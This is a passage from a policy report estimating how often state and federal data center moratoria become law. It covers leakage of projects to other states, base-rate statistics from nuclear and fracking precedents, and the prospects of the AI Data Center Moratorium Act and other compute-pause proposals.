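Data centers are easier to relocate than mines or wells because their customers can be far away. Depp (2026) makes the leakage argument from a free-market position in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*. He argues that demand for computing continues after a state blocks a data center, so the building "simply goes elsewhere" and takes its tax revenue with it. The state's residents still use the data center's services and may still share the cost of a regional grid. A pause can also help the largest technology companies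 by making existing data centers more valuable and keeping out new competitors.

Shared electricity markets support part of this argument. Capacity prices, which pay power plants to be available when demand is highest, rose recently on PJM, the country's largest regional grid. The consulting firm E3 attributed about half of the rise to growth in peak demand, mainly from data centers. A state on that grid could refuse every data center and still pay more because its neighbors accepted them. Depp does not identify a project that moved because of a moratorium, though, so his evidence shows that leakage is likely but not how large it is.

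New York's pause covers a small part of the national market. New York and New Jersey together have about 6 percent as much data center capacity as Virginia. Inside Climate News noted that a pause in Phoenix or Columbus, Ohio, would affect more construction.

But the pause might block more than existing capacity suggests. Developers had applied to build 39 more hyperscale data centers in New York. If each used at least 50 megawatts, they would need at least 1,950 megawatts in total, about three times what the two states now have. Many of those projects might never have gone ahead anyway, and some of the rest could move elsewhere.

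Local moratoria seem to have stopped even less. According to a 2026 Tom's Hardware headline, more than 300 local bans had delayed three projects. Many towns acted before any developer had applied, so there was often no project to delay. That count also leaves out developers who avoided towns with bans.

Whether a moratorium can succeed when projects move elsewhere depends on its purpose. A town that wants to avoid noise or protect its wells succeeds even if the data center opens 50 miles away. A state worried about paying for new power lines may succeed too. Relocation is a much bigger problem for a campaign to limit the country's total electricity use or computing power.

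Supporters also hope a pause will spread. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Inside Climate News that New York is a "trendsetter state" and that others may follow it. If they did, developers would have fewer places to go and leakage would fall. Texas acted three weeks later, but Governor Abbott cited problems with the Texas grid. No other state had paused data centers by early December.

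The other reply to the leakage argument is that a pause gives a state time to write better rules, which can apply long after construction resumes. Cole Jermyn of the Environmental Defense Fund said the effect of New York's order would depend on the detailed work regulators do next.

Depp answers that states can write such rules without stopping construction. In research funded by the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, E3 found that utilities had created at least 38 special rate schedules for large customers by early 2026, 30 of them since the start of 2025. Most of those utilities were in states that had no moratorium. Depp also argues that deposits and deadlines would remove speculative projects from Texas's queue better than a general freeze. Only 28 of 377 companies in a state survey provided the requested details about their plans.

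The older moratoria give supporters of a pause some encouragement. Connecticut's halt on wind farms was required to last until the state had written rules for them, and North Carolina kept renewing its moratorium until it had adopted permanent standards for hog waste. New York's crypto moratorium expired before the state had published a draft of its study, and no rules followed. The state's data center order would avoid that problem because it lasts until the environmental review is finished, but the governor can withdraw it sooner.

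## How often does a proposed moratorium become law?

A bill to halt data centers statewide has roughly a 5 to 10 percent chance of becoming law in the session when legislators consider it. The estimate is uncertain because legislators in only 16 states introduced such bills in 2025–26, and none had become law by early December 2026. The odds look much better over longer periods, since almost a third of the states have restricted new nuclear plants at some point since the 1970s.

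These figures are consistent because they measure successes as a share of different totals, which can be bills, states in one session, or states over several decades.

### Bills, states or decades

Counting bills usually gives a low rate because legislators often file the same text in both chambers, and only one copy can become law. Published lists include about 25 data center moratorium bills for 2025–26, counting each copy separately. Two pauses passed both chambers, or about 8 percent.

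Counting bills can also make growing support look like failure. Henrico Citizen's *Data center moratorium bills stack up ahead of Virginia legislative session* reports that Virginia legislators have filed several data center moratorium bills for the session that starts in January 2027. If one passed and four died, the passage rate per bill would be 20 percent, even though Virginia would have a moratorium.

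Counting states avoids this problem. Legislatures passed a bill in two of the 16 states that had one, or 13 percent. ION Analytics found that 46 states held regular sessions in 2026, and two of 46 is 4 percent. The 13 percent figure is a useful starting estimate for a state known to have a bill, while 4 percent is more suitable when all we know is that the legislature will meet.

Measured over decades, the success rate is the share of states that ever acted, regardless of how many times they tried. Sixteen of the 50 states (32 percent) restricted nuclear plants, and seven (14 percent) stopped fracking at some point.

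### The data center bills of 2025–26

With so few cases, the raw rate is a poor forecast. None of the 16 states had enacted a statute, but nobody should conclude that the next bill has no chance at all. A common correction is Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

estimated rate = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

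For no successes in 16 cases, this gives 1/18, or about 6 percent.

An exact 95 percent interval gives the range of plausible true rates. It leaves out rates so high or so low that a result at least as extreme as the observed one would happen less than 2.5 percent of the time. With no successes in 16 cases, the upper limit p solves (1 − p)¹⁶ = 0.025, which gives 21 percent. If each state's bill had a 21 percent chance of becoming law, all 16 would still fail about once in 40 tries.

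| What counts as a success | Successes | Raw rate | Laplace's rule | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both chambers passed it | 2 of 16 | 13% | 17% | 2–38% |
| It became a statute, leaving out New York | 0 of 15 | 0% | 6% | 0–22% |
| It became a statute, if New York's governor vetoes the bill | 0 of 16 | 0% | 6% | 0–21% |
| It became a statute, if she signs | 1 of 16 | 6% | 11% | 0.2–30% |

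The number of states is slightly uncertain. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 15, while adding a three-month pause proposed in Illinois, which only MultiState lists, would make 17. Using 15 or 17 changes the estimated rates by less than one percentage point. With 15 states, Laplace's rule gives a moratorium an 18 percent chance of passing both chambers and a 6 percent chance of becoming a statute.

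How to classify Vermont's H.727 matters more. Counting it as a moratorium, as ION Analytics does, would raise the number of legislatures that passed a pause to three, and the Laplace estimate from 17 to 22 percent. The estimate for statutes would stay the same, because the governor vetoed the bill.

Governor Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed New York's bill by December 2, so it is a censored case, meaning its outcome was not yet known. Leaving it out makes the estimate too low, because a bill that has passed both chambers is much more likely than most to become law.

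Bills in Delaware, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and South Carolina were also unfinished in mid-June, when those states' legislatures were still in session. None of the five had enacted a pause by early December. Excluding them and New York leaves no successes in ten, which gives a Laplace estimate of 8 percent and an upper limit of 31 percent.

### Will New York's bill become law?

Governors seldom veto ordinary bills. In 2025 Washington's legislature passed 423 bills and its governor fully vetoed only one, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Statistical Summary 2025* (2025). Vetoes of moratoria are more common. Excluding those on nuclear plants, at least 13 of the state moratoria and bans described so far reached a governor and became law, while governors vetoed three (New York's and New Jersey's fracking bills and Maine's data center bill). The veto rate is therefore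 about 19 percent, although moratoria that became law are probably easier to find than vetoed ones.

Hochul's delay is little indication of whether she will sign the bill. Hughes noted that Hochul often leaves larger or more controversial bills until late in the year, and that in 2025 she did not sign a bill on medical aid in dying until mid-December. Her executive order is a better reason to doubt that she will sign, because she may think the bill is no longer necessary.

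The expected Laplace estimate for statutes is 10 percent if she has an 81 percent chance of signing, as the earlier moratoria suggest, and 8 percent if her chance is 50 percent.

### Why the governors' orders need a separate count

New York's executive order doesn't belong among the successful bills because it needed only the governor's consent. Including it would exaggerate how often legislatures and governors agree on a moratorium, and would count New York twice if the governor later signed the bill.

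Pauses imposed by order have to be counted per state rather than per bill, because Texas had a pause but no moratorium bill. Two of the 50 states paused data centers by order in 2026, or 4 percent; Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 6 percent. Most governors who intervened took milder steps. ION Analytics listed seven who had taken executive action on data centers by mid-June, through measures such as advisory councils and cuts to tax breaks, and none halted construction.

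The orders and the bills are not independent. Hochul would have had less reason to act if the legislature had not passed a bill by large majorities. A developer or campaigner who cares only whether construction stops would therefore count New York as a success. On that measure, one of the 16 states with a bill ended up with a pause, and the Laplace estimate is 11 percent.

### Do moratorium bills do worse than other bills?

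Legislators introduced 130,120 state bills in the first half of 2025 and enacted 15,951, or 12 percent, according to Quorum's *2025 State Legislative Trends Report*. But FiscalNote's *2025 state sessions recap* gives a national average of 28 percent for 2025.

Much of the gap probably comes from the two companies averaging differently. Suppose one state enacts 50 of 100 bills and another enacts 50 of 900. Together they enact 100 of 1,000, or 10 percent, but the average of their separate rates, 50 percent and 5.6 percent, is 28 percent. Averaging by state gives small legislatures that enact a large share of their bills as much weight as huge ones that enact a small share. Quorum also stopped counting at the end of June, before some legislatures had finished.

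Passage rates differ widely between states. FiscalNote's *2024 state sessions recap* (2024) reported that Colorado passed 74 percent of its bills and New Jersey 0.5 percent. LexisNexis' *State legislative passage rates* found that passage rates had varied by less than 2 percent over four two-year sessions. A forecaster should therefore start from the specific legislature's record, when available, rather than a national average.

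Who introduces a bill matters as well. In Kansas, 129 of 707 bills (18 percent) became law in 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Summary of Legislation 2025* (2025). Committees introduced 126 of the 129, and individual legislators only three. A pause proposed by a single legislator there would probably have had much worse odds than 18 percent.

Bills on related subjects become law about as often as ordinary ones. States enacted 144 of 1,208 AI bills in 2025, or 12 percent, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. For data center bills of every kind, the rate is 10 percent by Bernard's figures (47 of about 473) and 19 percent by ION Analytics' (38 of around 200). ION Analytics' total covers the first half of 2026, although MultiState had found more than 300 bills in the first six weeks, according to the North Dakota Legislature memo. ION Analytics'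 38 successful bills produced only 30 laws because some were companion bills.

These failures don't prove that moratorium bills do worse than others. If each of the 16 states had a 12 percent chance of enacting one, all 16 would fail about 13 percent of the time (0.88¹⁶). The record is much harder to reconcile with FiscalNote's 28 percent, since at that rate all 16 would fail only about 0.5 percent of the time.

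Judging by ordinary passage rates, though, Laplace's rule starts with a guess that is far too high for a bill. It initially treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, so its starting guess is 50 percent. If we use 12 percent instead and still give the guess the weight of two cases, the estimate for statutes falls from 6 percent to about 1 percent (0.24/18). If Hochul signs New York's bill, the same method gives 7 percent.

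A federal moratorium starts from a lower base rate than a state one. Congress enacts about 5.5 percent of its bills, according to Quorum's *State legislatures versus Congress*, and none of the 43 data center bills that Bernard counted in Congress had become law by the end of July.

### Yearly rates for nuclear plants and fracking

For the older moratoria nobody has a full list of the bills that failed, so a rate per bill is impossible. The dates of the laws that passed are mostly known, however, and they allow a different calculation:

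yearly adoption rate = adoptions / state-years at risk

Each state contributes one state-year for every year up to and including the year it adopts its first restriction. Rhode Island, which acted in 1974, contributes two state-years to a count that starts in 1973. A state that never acted contributes one for every year in the count.

The nuclear figures below leave out Connecticut, Maine and New York, whose laws have no firm start date. The fracking figures begin in 2008 and use the first year of a statewide halt: 2008 in New York, 2015 in Maryland and 2021 in California.

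| Restriction | Period | States at the start | Adoptions | State-years at risk | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | 1973–1987 | 47 | 11 | 618 | 1.8% |
| Nuclear plants | 1988–2026 | 36 | 2 | 1,342 | 0.1% |
| Nuclear plants | 1973–2026 | 47 | 13 | 1,960 | 0.7% |
| Fracking, five states with a serious dispute | 2008–2026 | 5 | 3 | 61 | 4.9% |
| Fracking, if 30 states have oil or gas worth drilling | 2008–2026 | 30 | 3 | 536 | 0.6% |

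The nuclear average combines a wave of adoptions with a much slower period that followed. At the 1973–1987 rate, a state without a restriction had about a 16 percent chance of adopting one within ten years, compared with 1.5 percent at the later rate. Anyone applying these figures to data centers has to guess whether 2026 is the start of a wave or close to its peak.

The 1.8 percent rate is also somewhat inflated because the count starts in the year of the first known law. Starting in 1960, when utilities were already building reactors, would cut the rate to 0.9 percent.

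For fracking, the estimated rate depends most on which states are counted. The narrow count covers New York, Maryland, California, Pennsylvania and Colorado, which all had something to drill and a serious fight over whether to allow it. Three of the five stopped fracking, but this count leaves out states such as Texas that never came close to a halt. Counting the roughly 30 states assumed to have oil or gas worth drilling makes the yearly rate almost nine times lower. Only New York and Maryland acted through their legislatures, so the rate for statutes is lower still.

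By a similar calculation, two states paused data centers in the 100 state-years of 2025 and 2026, a rate of 2 percent, which is close to the nuclear rate of 1973–1987. However, both pauses were governors' orders, which are easier to issue and withdraw than the nuclear laws were to pass and repeal.

### How the records mislead

Any success rate based on older moratoria will be too high, because failed bills are poorly recorded. A moratorium bill that died in committee in 1985 may be recorded only in a legislature's printed journal. Even the lists of data center moratoria disagree, though researchers compiled them within months of the bills' introduction.

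The earlier comparison of 23 proposals is an extreme example of selection bias, because it includes only proposals that somebody wrote about, which favors the successful ones. Twelve of the 23 passed, which would imply a success rate of 52 percent. If the true number of failures were ten times the 11 known ones, because most were never recorded or studied, the rate would fall to about 10 percent (12/122).

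States also copy one another. Oregon's 1976 nuclear initiative closely followed California's, and legislators considering data center pauses in 2026 were reacting to the same news about electricity bills. The 16 states therefore provide less evidence than 16 independent trials would.

Statisticians can adjust for this by dividing the number of cases, n, by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how closely the cases' outcomes move together, from 0 for independent cases to 1 for identical ones. No one has measured ρ for moratoria. Even a ρ of 0.1 would reduce the 16 states to the equivalent of about six and raise the upper limit for statutes from 21 to 44 percent.

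An interval based on past votes can be badly wrong when campaigners learn from defeat. All seven nuclear ballot initiatives lost in 1976. Laplace's rule would have given the next one an 11 percent chance of passing, with an upper limit of 41 percent for the underlying rate. Voters then approved four of the next seven measures to restrict new plants, or 57 percent. The interval accounts for luck, but it assumes that future proposals will resemble past ones, and the later measures differed from those of 1976.

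Data center bills could change in the same way. Legislators have seen what happened to Maine's bill without an exemption for Jay, and some will write narrower versions. The change could also make moratoria less likely if new rules on electricity costs satisfy legislators who might have supported one. The North Dakota Legislature memo describes such a shift, from broad opposition to data centers toward targeted regulation.

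### A range for the next bill

When legislators in a state introduce a data center moratorium, a reasonable estimate of the chance that it becomes law that session is 5 to 10 percent, though anything from 1 to 20 percent is defensible. The chance that it passes both chambers is higher, around 12 to 17 percent.

These choices move the estimate most:

| Assumption | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| New York's bill fails | 6% |
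| New York's bill becomes law | 11% |
| New York's bill fails, and the starting guess is 12% instead of 50% | 1% |
| A governor's order counts as a success | 11% |
| The state is any of the 46 in session, with or without a bill | 2% |
| Legislators try in five sessions, with a 6% chance each time | 25% |

The 25 percent figure assumes that each attempt is independent of the last. That is unlikely, because a legislature that rejects a moratorium once probably has lasting reasons to reject it again. But supporters can return with a better bill, as they did for crypto mines in New York, or try again after an election changes who controls the state. Maine will have a new governor in 2027, so its odds are probably well above 10 percent if legislators pass a similar bill again. The odds are probably near the bottom of the range in a state where last year's bill never got a committee vote.

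## What do these cases imply for a pause on AI computing power?

A compute pause, meaning a halt or cap on the computing power available for AI, could take three forms. States could stop issuing permits for data centers, Congress could halt their construction nationwide, or governments could limit AI chips or the training of AI models. The record of state moratoria is a good guide to state permit halts, a partial guide to a national construction halt, and almost no guide to limits on chips or training. A national halt before 2029 is very unlikely, mainly because President Trump supports data centers.

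### Three kinds of compute pause

| | State permit freeze | National halt on data centers | Cap on chips or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stops | New sites in one state | New sites across the country | Chip sales, or training above a set amount of computing |
| What continues | Existing sites; construction in other states | Existing sites; construction abroad | Anything below the cap |
| Closest precedent | New York's 2026 order | Federal bans on offshore leases | Cambridge's 1976 halt on some DNA experiments |

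Lessons about bargaining probably carry over to Congress, because its members also answer to unions, businesses and people who live near proposed sites. But the veto points are different, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes and a House majority, and then either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

The state moratoria all restricted facilities, which inspectors can visit, whereas a cap on training would restrict how a company uses a facility. A company may use the same data center to train AI models and to answer users' requests, so a regulator would need to know how many chips the company used, for how long and for what.

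The best-known proposals of this kind came from outside government. In March 2023, more than 1,000 business leaders and researchers signed an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked AI companies to stop for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. A later statement, backed by the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public supported it. No major AI company paused, and neither proposal became law.

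### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

The main proposal in Congress cites both statements but would restrict data centers rather than AI training. Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vermont) introduced it on March 25, 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (D-New York) introduced a House version on June 24. The sponsors said the bill would slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

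Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a site counts as an AI data center if it meets either of two tests. The first covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale," but sets no minimum size and does not define scale. The second covers sites above 20 megawatts that either cool their hardware with liquid or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. Both features suggest equipment dense enough for AI chips, so a developer could not escape the second test by claiming that such a site had another purpose.

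The bill would stop upgrades as well as new construction, including projects already under way, but it does not define "upgrade". If replacing old chips with newer ones counted as an upgrade, the bill would nearly freeze the computing power of existing AI data centers. Otherwise, companies could keep adding computing power in their existing buildings.

The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws to ensure that:

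- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before companies release them;
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies prevent job losses;
- new data centers don't raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and do create union jobs;
- affected communities can reject a data center.

One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. This requirement matters most because one Congress cannot bind the next. A later Congress could ignore the other conditions and end the moratorium with a one-sentence law, but the moratorium would continue until it did.

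The bill is therefore a conditional moratorium, like the nuclear waste laws, but Congress could meet the condition itself. Virginia's uranium ban is a closer match because only the legislature can meet its condition, which it has not done in more than 40 years. If the federal bill became law, a majority of either chamber, 41 senators, or a president backed by just over a third of either chamber could keep the moratorium in force.

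The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. Few if any countries have such laws, so the ban would initially cover most of the world. It could not remove chips already abroad or stop other countries from making their own.

### The bill's prospects in Congress

The Senate bill has no cosponsors and went to the Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US SB4214*, 2026). The House bill had nine cosponsors when it was introduced (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026) and went to two committees. Both bills will die when the current Congress ends in January 2027, though the sponsors can reintroduce them.

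Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026. Two weeks later, Representative Jim McGovern and several current and incoming colleagues urged Congress to pass the bill, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). McGovern is the top Democrat on the committee that decides which bills reach the House floor.

Democratic leaders have been more cautious. Siegel (2026), in *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, interviewed Frank Pallone, who is in line to chair the House energy committee. Pallone endorsed a national pause in June but by July wanted to try regulation first and keep a moratorium as a fallback. The party's House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had not endorsed a pause, and its Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, said of his caucus, "we have not said, 'Don't build data centers.'"

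In November Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium. His spokesperson said it should last until Congress guaranteed that rates would not rise, according to a Washington Examiner article on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page. Congress could meet that condition much more easily than the conditions in Sanders's bill.

Congress may deal with electricity costs without a pause, as many states did. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would speed up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects and make AI companies pay for the grid improvements they need (Greenwood 2026, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*). The vote only opened debate, but the bill attracted far more support than a moratorium has.

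### When the reason is AI itself

Bernard found that state data center bills almost never object to AI itself. The state record therefore shows how legislators respond to complaints about electricity, water and noise, but it provides very little evidence of how they would respond to a warning that AI could escape human control. In Congress, by contrast, at least 13 of the 43 data center bills he counted mention AI in their titles.

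A coalition built on concern about electricity bills could shrink if someone else agrees to pay those bills. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that AI companies can soften support for statewide moratoria by promising to cover electricity costs and reduce local environmental harm. Those promises would not address the concerns of people worried about AI itself, who might then lose many of their allies.

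People can also oppose a nearby data center without wanting to slow AI. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC poll in which 40 percent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement opposed a data center within 10 miles of their home and 29 percent supported one. Of these supporters, 27 percent wanted a pause in advanced AI development while Congress worked on regulations, and nearly 55 percent wanted companies to continue. Other voters may be more willing to pause.

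A pause aimed at AI's dangers would need a different design from New York's, which exempts completed applications and smaller sites. Those exemptions are reasonable if the aim is to protect the grid, but companies could still train AI models at the exempt sites.

Opponents have sometimes stopped a project for reasons unrelated to the facility itself. Lowther's *The Pressure to Build Data Centers—and the Growing Pushback* describes North Star, a 1970s plan to ship Soviet natural gas to Philadelphia. The project ended in 1974, when Congress cut off federal financing over the Soviet Union's human rights record. Cutting off federal financing would probably not stop data centers, because large technology companies can pay for them without federal loans.

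### Federal halts and the Cambridge precedent

| Halt | Start | End | Method | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New offshore oil and gas leases | 1982 | September 2008 | Yearly budget laws | Congress let it lapse |
| New approvals for natural gas exports | January 2024 | January 2025 | Energy Department decision | A judge blocked it in July 2024; a new president ended it |
| New permits for offshore wind | January 2025 | December 2025 | Presidential memorandum | A judge struck it down |
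| Riskier DNA experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts | July 1976 | February 1977 | City council vote | The city adopted safety rules |

The offshore drilling ban began as a line in the Interior Department's budget that barred the department from spending money on new leases off part of California. Congress later extended the ban to most of the Atlantic and Pacific coasts. It expired every year, but Congress renewed it inside spending laws it had to pass anyway, so a president who wanted to end the ban would have had to veto a much larger bill. It lasted until 2008, when gasoline passed $4 a gallon.

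Most state moratoria with a fixed end date expired on time, but the drilling ban shows that a short moratorium can last for decades if its renewal is attached to something legislators need. North Carolina's wind moratorium similarly passed as part of a solar energy law. But a budget ban would do less to stop data centers than offshore drilling, because the federal government controls the seabed, while developers put most data centers on private land.

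The two more recent halts relied on existing requirements for federal approval. In January 2024 President Biden's administration stopped approving gas exports to countries without a free trade agreement while it updated its studies. Already approved projects could continue. Sixteen states sued, and a judge blocked the halt after about five months. President Trump formally ended it on his first day in office.

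On the same day, Trump stopped new leases and permits for offshore wind. In December 2025 a judge struck down the halt on permits, but the ban on new leases remained. Later that month the administration ordered construction to stop at five wind farms, citing national security. By early February judges had let all five projects resume.

A president can therefore halt projects quickly, but judges or the next president may soon undo the halt. Data centers would be harder for a president to pause because no federal agency licenses them. A lasting national halt would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

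Cambridge is the closest precedent for a pause over the danger of research itself. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA experiments, which combine genes from different organisms. Some scientists feared that altered bacteria could escape and spread disease. After public hearings, the city council halted the two riskiest of four categories of experiment for three months, then extended the halt. Lower-risk work continued.

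A board made up mostly of residents without scientific training then questioned experts for several months. In January 1977 it recommended allowing the research with safeguards slightly stricter than the federal guidelines, and the council wrote those safeguards into law the next month. Cambridge later became one of the world's leading centers of biotechnology.

Cambridge's halt shows that a government can pause research over a disputed danger and then let it resume. The halt was short partly because the board had specific safeguards to approve, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria. Officials deciding when to end an AI pause would also need specific safeguards to approve, and AI researchers disagree about which ones would be enough. Cambridge also could not stop the same experiments in other cities.

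### Arguments for and against applying the state record

Computing can move more easily than most industries that states have paused. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that faced opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line to Mississippi, where it could still affect people in Memphis. AI Now, a research group critical of the technology industry, sees such moves as a reason for a national moratorium with a time limit.

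A simple calculation shows how much relocation weakens a state pause:

fall in national construction = state's share of construction × (1 − leakage rate)

If a state with 20 percent of planned construction halted it and companies moved 80 percent of that construction to other states, the national total would fall by only 4 percent. A federal halt would prevent moves between states, but companies could still build abroad. Tim Kaine, a Democratic senator from Virginia, said a moratorium would signal to other nations that the United States was "giving up leadership," according to E&E News' *Data center moratorium a fault line in Dem primaries*.

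Data centers also have strong national support. Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, reported that Trump considers them critical to winning an AI race against China. Five technology companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centers in 2026, and building unions are lobbying for them in Congress and in the states.

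Another objection is that a temporary pause could do permanent damage. In the Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before* (2026), the former Trump official Alex Pfeiffer argues that the United States lost its ability to build reactors when suppliers and skilled workers left the industry, while China kept building. Any long halt does erode expertise. But state moratoria contributed little to the nuclear decline, since reactor orders also stopped in states without restrictions.

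Broad and growing opposition to data centers is the main reason to expect more success than the state record implies. In YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026), 51 percent called new data centers bad for the country and 20 percent called them good. POLITICO's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) found that the share opposed to a data center within three miles of home had risen from 28 percent in January to 50 percent in October. By comparison, only about a third of voters supported the nuclear initiatives of 1976.

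The opposition also crosses party lines. Levy describes conservative ranchers and farmers working with left-leaning environmental groups. *The BAAJA Data Center Trap* (Symons, 2026) reports that Kevin Roberts, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, called the Republican position on data centers an "underappreciated mistake." A post-election analysis cited in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) found that lawmakers who had most strongly supported faster construction were the most likely to lose.

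These groups agree that data centers cause problems, but many of them may not want construction to stop. In Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), the economist Matt Hasan distinguished "a coalition demanding accountability" from one ready to halt construction nationally. The state results support his distinction, because legislatures passed many rules on costs but no pause became law. Broad opposition probably raises the odds of regulation more than the odds of a moratorium.

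### A step-by-step estimate

Five steps must succeed before a pause limits AI computing power. The ranges below are this report's judgments, informed by the cases, and each assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. "Enough capacity" means that the pause reduces the data center capacity companies add nationwide by at least 10 percent for a year, after accounting for projects that move elsewhere in the country.

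| Step | An average state, one session | Congress, 2027–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone introduces a bill | 30–50% | 95–99% |
| Both chambers pass it | 12–17% | 3–10% |
| The governor or president signs it, or legislators override a veto | 40–60% | 10–25% |
| It survives in court | 90–97% | 85–95% |
| It covers enough capacity | 1–3% | 40–70% |
| All five | 0.01–0.15% | 0.1–1.6% |

Based on the first four steps, an average state has about a 1 to 5 percent chance of a lasting pause in a legislative session. The range for signing is lower than the record of older moratoria suggests because Maine's governor vetoed her state's bill and New York's governor has not acted on hers. The last step is by far the hardest because few states have enough construction to affect the national total.

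Virginia is an exception. Its legislators already plan a bill for 2027, and a pause there might have a 20 to 50 percent chance of covering enough capacity. But Virginia's large industry makes the bill less likely to pass.

The range for passage in Congress is low because of the Senate's 60-vote rule and the reluctance of Democratic leaders. Trump would probably veto a moratorium, but he might sign one because a bill with 60 Senate votes would need some Republican support. The range for capacity is below 100 percent because a version that could pass would probably exempt projects already under construction.

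The midpoints of the ranges put the chance of a national pause in 2027–28 at about 0.5 percent. The step most likely to change is the president's signature, because Trump's term ends in January 2029. If a later president were 80 to 95 percent likely to sign and nothing else changed, the overall chance would rise to about 3 percent, and Congress would then be the main obstacle.

No similar estimate is possible for a cap on chips or training, because the state cases include nothing close enough to start from.

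### What a pause would probably need

The cases suggest six preconditions. The first three mainly affect whether a pause becomes law, and the others affect how well it works.

| Precondition | Evidence | Does the Sanders bill meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The governor or president accepts it | Only one of the 12 successful state moratoria had an opposed governor | No |
| Few people stand to lose, or the terms protect those who do | True of all 12 successes | No, it would stop projects under way |
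| Support would survive a cheaper remedy | Many states passed rules on costs instead of a pause | Unclear |
| Officials have clear legal authority | Judges blocked the federal halts on gas exports and wind permits | Yes, if it passes |
| Someone can meet the condition for ending it | Connecticut and Cambridge wrote rules and let work resume | Yes, but only by passing a new law |
| Companies can't easily build elsewhere | Data centers can move between states | Within the country, but only partly abroad |

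No single precondition guarantees success, and the evidence for the second could be coincidental. Supporters of a compute pause would find it hard to meet all six, because the concessions that help a bill pass usually reduce what it stops. For example, a national bill that spared every data center already under construction would have a better chance of passing, but AI computing power would keep growing for years as companies finished those projects.
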